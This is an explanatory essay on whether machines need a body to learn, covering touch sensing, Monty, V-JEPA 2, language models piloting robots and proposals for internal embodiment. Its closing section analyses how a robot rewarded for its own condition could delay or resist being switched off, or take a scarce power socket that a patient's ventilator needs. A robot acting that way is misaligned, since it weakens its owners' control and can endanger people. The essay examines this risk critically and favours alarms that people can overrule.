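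The shortage of touch data may matter less when a robot has to learn only one task. SimpleTouch uses, without changing it, a network that other researchers had trained to interpret touch images. With only 50 demonstrations per task, it averaged 77.5% on six simulated tasks. FTP-1, a policy that its developers had first trained on a large collection of robot touch data, averaged 66.7% after the same 50 demonstrations. Robots that have to handle thousands of unfamiliar objects will probably need much more data, but these experiments don't show how much.

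### Senses that people lack

Engineers can choose sensors that separate states no human could tell apart. A contact microphone that takes 44,100 readings a second can register vibrations of up to about 22,000 cycles a second, while human skin responds only up to roughly 1,000. A thermal camera can distinguish a hot pan from a cold one across a room, although the two look identical to a cook. Lidar, which many self-driving cars use, sends out pulses of light and times their return, which takes about 67 billionths of a second for an object ten metres away. The difference in delay separates a small box nearby from a large box farther off, which can look the same in a single photograph.

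Cameras can also give a robot a sense of touch. IBTimes UK's *Scientists Develop Robotic Arm That Can Feel Touch* describes EmArm, a robot arm from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with tiny cameras beneath a soft skin that covers most of its length. It can distinguish two points of contact 18.2 millimetres apart, while people typically need a gap of 30 to 50 millimetres on their arms. In one test, a moving obstacle such as a person's hand entered the arm's path where its vision system could not detect it. The arm sensed the contact, stopped, and planned another route.

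Extra sensors also miss some information. A thermal camera can't read the label on a jar. A car with lidar and no ordinary camera could measure the distance to a traffic light to within a few centimetres, but it would get the same reading whether the light was red or green.

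## Whether learning requires a body

People who say that learning requires a body may mean that a learner has to act and not only watch, that it needs a physical body, or that it needs a body whose upkeep matters to it. If the first claim is right, a machine could not learn to open jars just from recordings of people opening them. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A character in a video game acts without a physical body, and a factory robot has a physical body but no stake in keeping it in good condition.

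### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment comparing acting with watching. They raised most of their kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs on a small carousel with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness, and its steps turned the carousel, which carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

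The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and they avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The passengers did neither reliably, although their eyes reacted to light and followed moving objects. After two days of running free in a lighted room, the passengers behaved normally too.

All of these tests required a movement, so the passengers may have seen as well as the other kittens but not learned to connect sight with moving their paws. Unlike a video model, a passenger could also move its legs without affecting what it saw, and it may have learned that its own efforts made no difference. The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to act to guide their actions by sight, but weaker evidence that they need to act to see.

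### Learning an object by moving over it

Hawkins thinks people learn about the world mainly by moving. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of a new house, which people get to know by walking from room to room, opening doors and looking left and right. He granted that people can also learn from books.

Hawkins's theory explains how this might work in the cortical columns of the neocortex. A fingertip on a mug touches only a small patch at a time. As the finger moves, a column stores each feature it senses with that feature's location in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the mug instead of the room. These features and locations make up the column's model of the mug. Other columns do the same for other patches of skin or parts of the retina, and together they settle on a shared answer about the object through a process Hawkins calls voting. *The Thousand Brains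 Project* (2024) extends reference frames to abstract concepts, but the published tests are about objects.

Hawkins and his colleagues have built a program called Monty on these principles. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested it on 77 simulated household objects. Monty's camera zooms in so far that it sees only a small patch, and the program records where the patch is, which way the surface faces and curves, and its colour. When the camera moves, Monty updates its position:

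new location on the object = old location + movement

To recognise an object, Monty starts with many guesses about what it is looking at and where. A curved red patch, for example, might belong to a mug or a bowl. If the camera then moves five centimetres to the right and detects a handle, Monty counts that as evidence for the mug and against the bowl, because its model of the bowl has nothing at that location.

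| Test | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Angles Monty had seen while learning | 98.6% |
| New angles | 93.0% |
| New angles and noisy sensor readings | 88.1% |
| New angles, noisy readings and every surface turned blue | 73.1% |

Monty had learned each object from only 14 angles. It can also choose where to look. If the handle in view could belong to a fork or a spoon, Monty compares its models of the two, finds the place where they differ most and moves the camera there. This helped only a little, because the program already had a good rule for following edges and curves. Accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.4%, and the typical number of steps fell from 30 to 28.

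The results show that a learner can do a lot with small glimpses if it tracks how its sensor has moved, but not that it has to choose the movements. While Monty was learning, its camera followed a fixed spiral, and the researchers told it which object it was looking at and how the object was turned. A second copy of Monty could have learned the same models from a recording that included the camera's position.

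A learner that runs its own tests has a different advantage, because it can aim them at what it doesn't yet know. Suppose a robot has 1,000 grip settings and needs the weakest one that will hold a jar. Trying the middle setting rules out half of the possibilities, and ten such tests are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A machine that watches someone try settings at random usually has to see both the strongest setting that fails and the weakest that works, which takes about 1,500 tests on average. But a machine that watches the robot's ten tests learns as much as the robot does.

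### What a million hours of video teach

Internet video contains a vast number of other people's experiments. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model at Meta to find out how much a machine can learn from them. It first received more than a million hours of video, with no record of the commands or muscle movements behind what it saw. The researchers hid parts of each clip and had the model predict them, though not pixel by pixel. One network turned the visible parts into lists of numbers, and another guessed the numbers for the hidden parts. Training reduced the difference:

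|predicted numbers − actual numbers|

A model trained this way can learn the path of a moving ball without predicting the position of every blade of grass behind it. One such model, with a small network added to label the actions, was correct on 77.3% of clips in a test of motion understanding.

The researchers then trained a smaller network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the scene would change after a given movement of a robot arm. To plan, the system predicted the results of possible movements and looked for ones that would bring the scene closer to a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, without any training on those tasks or any reward.

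The model was trained on more than 16,000 hours of video for each hour of robot data, and the robot data came from an existing public collection. The model had never moved an arm before the researchers tested it. This is strong evidence against the claim that a learner must perform the actions it learns from. But it suggests that some of the data has to include actions, since ordinary video doesn't show which motor command produces which change.

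Video can also leave causes unclear. If every cook on film salts the water just before it boils, a system that only watches can't tell whether the salt makes it boil. It would need a film in which somebody leaves out the salt, while a robot at the stove could leave it out and see whether the water still boils.

Mur-Labadia and colleagues continued this line of work with V-JEPA 2.1 in 2026, and *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) applies the same kind of prediction to robot control. The robot company Figure pays people to film themselves, and they have uploaded more than 16 million videos, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. In September 2026, Figure tested what this data adds by having its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never entered. Robots trained with the human data completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for those trained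 without it, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure kept the task-specific robot data and other training conditions the same.

Examples of people performing tasks may help a machine learn only if it has already been trained on robot data. Physical Intelligence, another robot company, compared how its model represented examples of people and of robots performing tasks. With little or no earlier training on robots, the model represented the two as unrelated. The representations became similar only after the company had trained the model on a large and varied collection of robot data.

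### The world as its own model

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers should have started with seeing and moving rather than language and reasoning. He concluded that seeing and moving are the hard part because evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could do both, but comparatively little time after that to produce language and reasoning. He also distrusted tests in simplified worlds, because the designer has already decided what counts as a wall or a cup, while a robot in the real world has to work that out for itself.

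Brooks built robots without a central map or plan. One layer of simple circuits steered a robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer worked from the sensors. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) quotes his principle that "the world is its own best model". A stored map is wrong as soon as someone moves a chair, but a robot that looks again will see where the chair is now.

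But looking again isn't always enough. A robot can't observe the result of dropping a glass without dropping it, so it needs some way to predict what would happen.

Spinelli and Martins tested whether a model without a body could supply such predictions. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that had learned from text and images, control a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. After each movement, the model received a new picture and chose whether to drive forward, reverse or turn. It had to find and touch a toy penguin, and it succeeded in four of five trials. In the failed trial, the robot got stuck against a table leg that it had no sensor to detect. When the task was to knock the penguin over, the model succeeded in two of five trials.

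In one run, the robot drove forward until the penguin disappeared off the left edge of the picture. The model inferred that the penguin was now further to the left and turned the robot that way. Later in the run, the robot lost sight of the penguin again and headed for a different one in the background.

Spinelli and Martins think their results challenge the view that physical understanding requires a body. But ten trials are not many, and people with bodies wrote the text and took most of the pictures the model learned from. Brooks could also point out that the robot did best when it followed his advice. After it hit the penguin, it backed away to see whether the toy had fallen, then hit it again.

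### A child's eyes and a model's library

LeCun, who worked on V-JEPA 2, argues that text alone contains too little information about the world. In early 2024 he compared a language model with a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He assumed that the child's two optic nerves have a million fibres each and that a fibre carries 10 bytes a second. The child has then received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

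of visual data. A large language model learned from about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child is ahead by a factor of nearly 60, which LeCun rounded to 50.

This factor depends heavily on the assumptions. In later talks LeCun assumed that each fibre carries only one byte a second and that the language model is trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens of three bytes each. The child then receives about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes and the model 0.9 × 10¹⁴, so the two amounts are similar. A weaker form of LeCun's point still holds, because a child gets as much data through its eyes in four years as a model gets from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

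Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By the earlier figures, a child staring at a blank wall receives more than a billion bytes a minute. Children born blind receive almost nothing through their optic nerves, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of visual data as LeCun's four-year-old has received, but she is still much better at handling objects. The amount of visual data can't explain her advantage. She also has a sense of touch, a brain that evolution has prepared for the task, and years of practice at picking things up.

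LeCun's comparison supports the case that learning requires senses but doesn't show that it requires a body. V-JEPA 2 is an attempt to build a machine that learns to act "largely by observation".

### Practice in simulation

Robot companies already depend on the kind of digital environments Ma and Narayanan have in mind. One controller keeps Figure's humanoid balanced and coordinates its joints. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, it learned entirely in simulation, by imitating more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement in over 200,000 environments at once. If each environment ran at normal speed, one hour of training would provide almost 23 years of practice. The engineers varied the simulated conditions widely so that the controller would also work on real robots, which it did.

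The controller needed a body to practise with, but a simulated one was enough. Its success still depends on the simulator, which responds only in the ways its programmers have provided for. They can program gravity in a line or two, but the contact between a fingertip and a wet plate is much harder to model. This is one reason robots learn to walk in simulation more easily than they learn to wash dishes.

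### General models at the controls

If learning to act doesn't require a body, a general model might be able to operate a robot well. Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested this in *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They used language models from several companies, mostly in simulation, and the results depended heavily on how much the model had to control.

| What the model controlled | Result |
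|---|---|
| A robot arm, one movement at a time | Completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| A humanoid's joints | Never stood up from a collapsed position |
| A four-legged robot's joints, through a program the model wrote | The best models balanced for nearly two seconds |
| A four-legged robot, through a ready-made walking controller | Best score of 54 out of 100 on navigation tasks |

The researchers paused the simulation while a model computed each decision. Controlling the legs directly in real time would require about 83 decisions a second, and the models made fewer than one.

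They also paired the language models with a policy already trained to control the arm. On familiar tasks, the policy did better alone than with any language model supervising it. Supervision helped more on three new tasks that the policy couldn't do at all, where Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

The models' main weakness was keeping track of the robot's position and heading. Most extra pictures helped little with this, but a compass that gave the heading in degrees helped every model. On the arm, a pointer that reported what an object was and how far away it was raised Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. No model completed a lap of an office corridor with a real four-legged robot. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, sent the robot charging at a glass door because it had seen its target reflected in the glass. Newer models outperformed older ones on most tests,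 so these figures may already understate what the latest models can do.

Robots trained for a specific job are far more reliable. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) describes a wheeled robot called Memo that learned from people wearing gloves with sensors. The model then learned from the mistakes of a fleet of robots practising at the company. But Memo's makers do not yet consider it reliable at vacuuming or making coffee. Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), a review of the field, reports that robots that navigate by themselves were in commercial use, delivering food and inspecting remote sites. Most handling of objects was still confined to laboratories, apart from simple work such as picking items in warehouses.

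Brooks was right that manual tasks would prove harder for machines than many kinds of abstract reasoning. Robots are improving, though not quite in the way he expected. They learn from recordings of people, simulated practice and experience pooled from many machines, so no single robot needs to gain all that experience itself.

### Needs of its own

All of these machines learned without having to keep themselves alive. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) think the machines lack something important as a result. The colleagues include Damasio, who studied Elliot and the gambling task. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, in which a system continually monitors its own state. Robotics has concentrated on the external kind. People sense hunger, temperature and other internal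 states through interoception, and they have to keep these states within narrow limits to survive. Kadambi and colleagues argue that bodily signals are therefore a fundamentally different sort of data from a view of a lake.

To show what current models lack, researchers tested them with a picture of a few dots placed at a person's joints, which people recognise at once as a human figure. Gemini 2.0 called it a constellation. Later models recognised the figure, but not when it was rotated by 20 degrees. This is weak evidence for the importance of internal embodiment, because the picture tests vision and Gemini improved from one version to the next without any internal embodiment.

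The proposal itself doesn't depend on that example. Kadambi and colleagues want models to have variables for things like energy and heat, which would change over time and alter what the model finds rewarding. In 2014 the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had worked out a formula for rewards of this kind. Each bodily quantity has a set point, the level at which the body does best. In a simple version with two quantities, the distance from the set points is

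D = √(x² + y²)

where x and y measure how far each quantity is from its set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose a robot works best with its battery at 80% and its electronics at 40°C. To put charge and temperature on a common scale, let one unit equal 10 percentage points of charge or 5°C. After a morning's work, the battery is at 50% and the electronics are at 60°C. The robot is three units short of charge and four units too hot, so its distance from the ideal state, D, is √(9 + 16) = 5.

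- **Charge at once.** The battery reaches 80%, but charging warms the robot to 65°C. D is √(0 + 25) = 5, so the reward is 0.
- **Rest in the shade.** The robot cools to 40°C and uses another 10 points of charge, which leaves it at 40%. D is √(16 + 0) = 4, so the reward is 1.

Resting scores higher. If the robot then charges to 80% and warms to 45°C, D falls to 1 and the robot earns another 3 points. A robot with a fixed reward for charging would have gone straight to the charger even though it was overheating.

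The formula also makes the value of an action depend on need. Gaining ten percentage points of charge earns a reward at 50%, but at 80% it takes a cool robot past its set point, and the robot loses a point of reward. The robot also cannot gain by running its battery down in order to recharge it. Recharging only wins back the reward lost while the battery drained, and because later rewards count for less, the robot ends up slightly behind.

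### Whether the robot has an emotion

The robot has a motivation, since it learns from its reward to rank some states of its body above others. It also has a simple form of appraisal, because the same event can be good or bad for it depending on its condition. People would probably call the result hunger or discomfort more readily than fear, and many psychologists class hunger as a drive, not an emotion.

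A designer could make it more like an emotion by having a sudden rise in D trigger a coordinated response that also keeps the robot cautious near the place afterwards. Kadambi and colleagues describe interoception as the foundation of consciousness, but a number for battery charge is far from enough evidence that a machine is conscious.

### More careful or more dangerous

Kadambi and colleagues expect internal embodiment to make AI safer. They suggest that a machine that models its own needs could respond better to people's needs and might be less likely to seem indifferent to harm. They cite research in which learning agents helped each other only when one's internal state was linked to the other's.

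The formula shows why the link matters. Suppose robot A is at its set points and robot B's battery is three units low. A can give B two units of charge, which would leave A two units short and B one. If A's reward covers only its own body, D rises from 0 to 2, so A loses 2 points by sharing. If the reward covers both bodies, D falls from 3 to √(4 + 1), or about 2.2, so A gains about 0.8. If the reward covered only B, D would fall from 3 to 1, and A would gain 2. A therefore helps because its reward includes B, and its own needs reduce its incentive to share.

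A robot with a stake in its own condition would avoid cliffs, fires and collisions, and people nearby would benefit. But a heavy robot can roll over someone's foot without damaging itself, so its own needs give it no reason to avoid that.

Such a stake might also give a robot another reason to resist its owner. The coffee robot protected itself only to deliver the coffee, whereas this robot is rewarded for its own condition. Keramati and Gutkin's formula limits the danger if rewards simply stop when someone switches the robot off, because the most it can gain by staying on is its present distance from the set points. A cool robot with the right charge gains nothing by resisting. The hot robot with a low charge in the example could gain up to 5 points, so it has a reason to delay being switched off until it has rested and charged. Rewarding the robot for every hour it stayed on would remove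 that limit.

Shortages are the most dangerous case. If a hospital has one working socket, a robot with a low battery and a patient's ventilator may both need it. One of the tests that Kadambi and colleagues propose would reward an agent for keeping its energy and temperature stable even when this conflicts with its assigned task. That suits a Mars robot whose work can wait until morning, but not a robot during a rescue. Engineers can get much of the same caution from a low-battery alarm that a person can overrule, without making the robot's own condition one of its goals.
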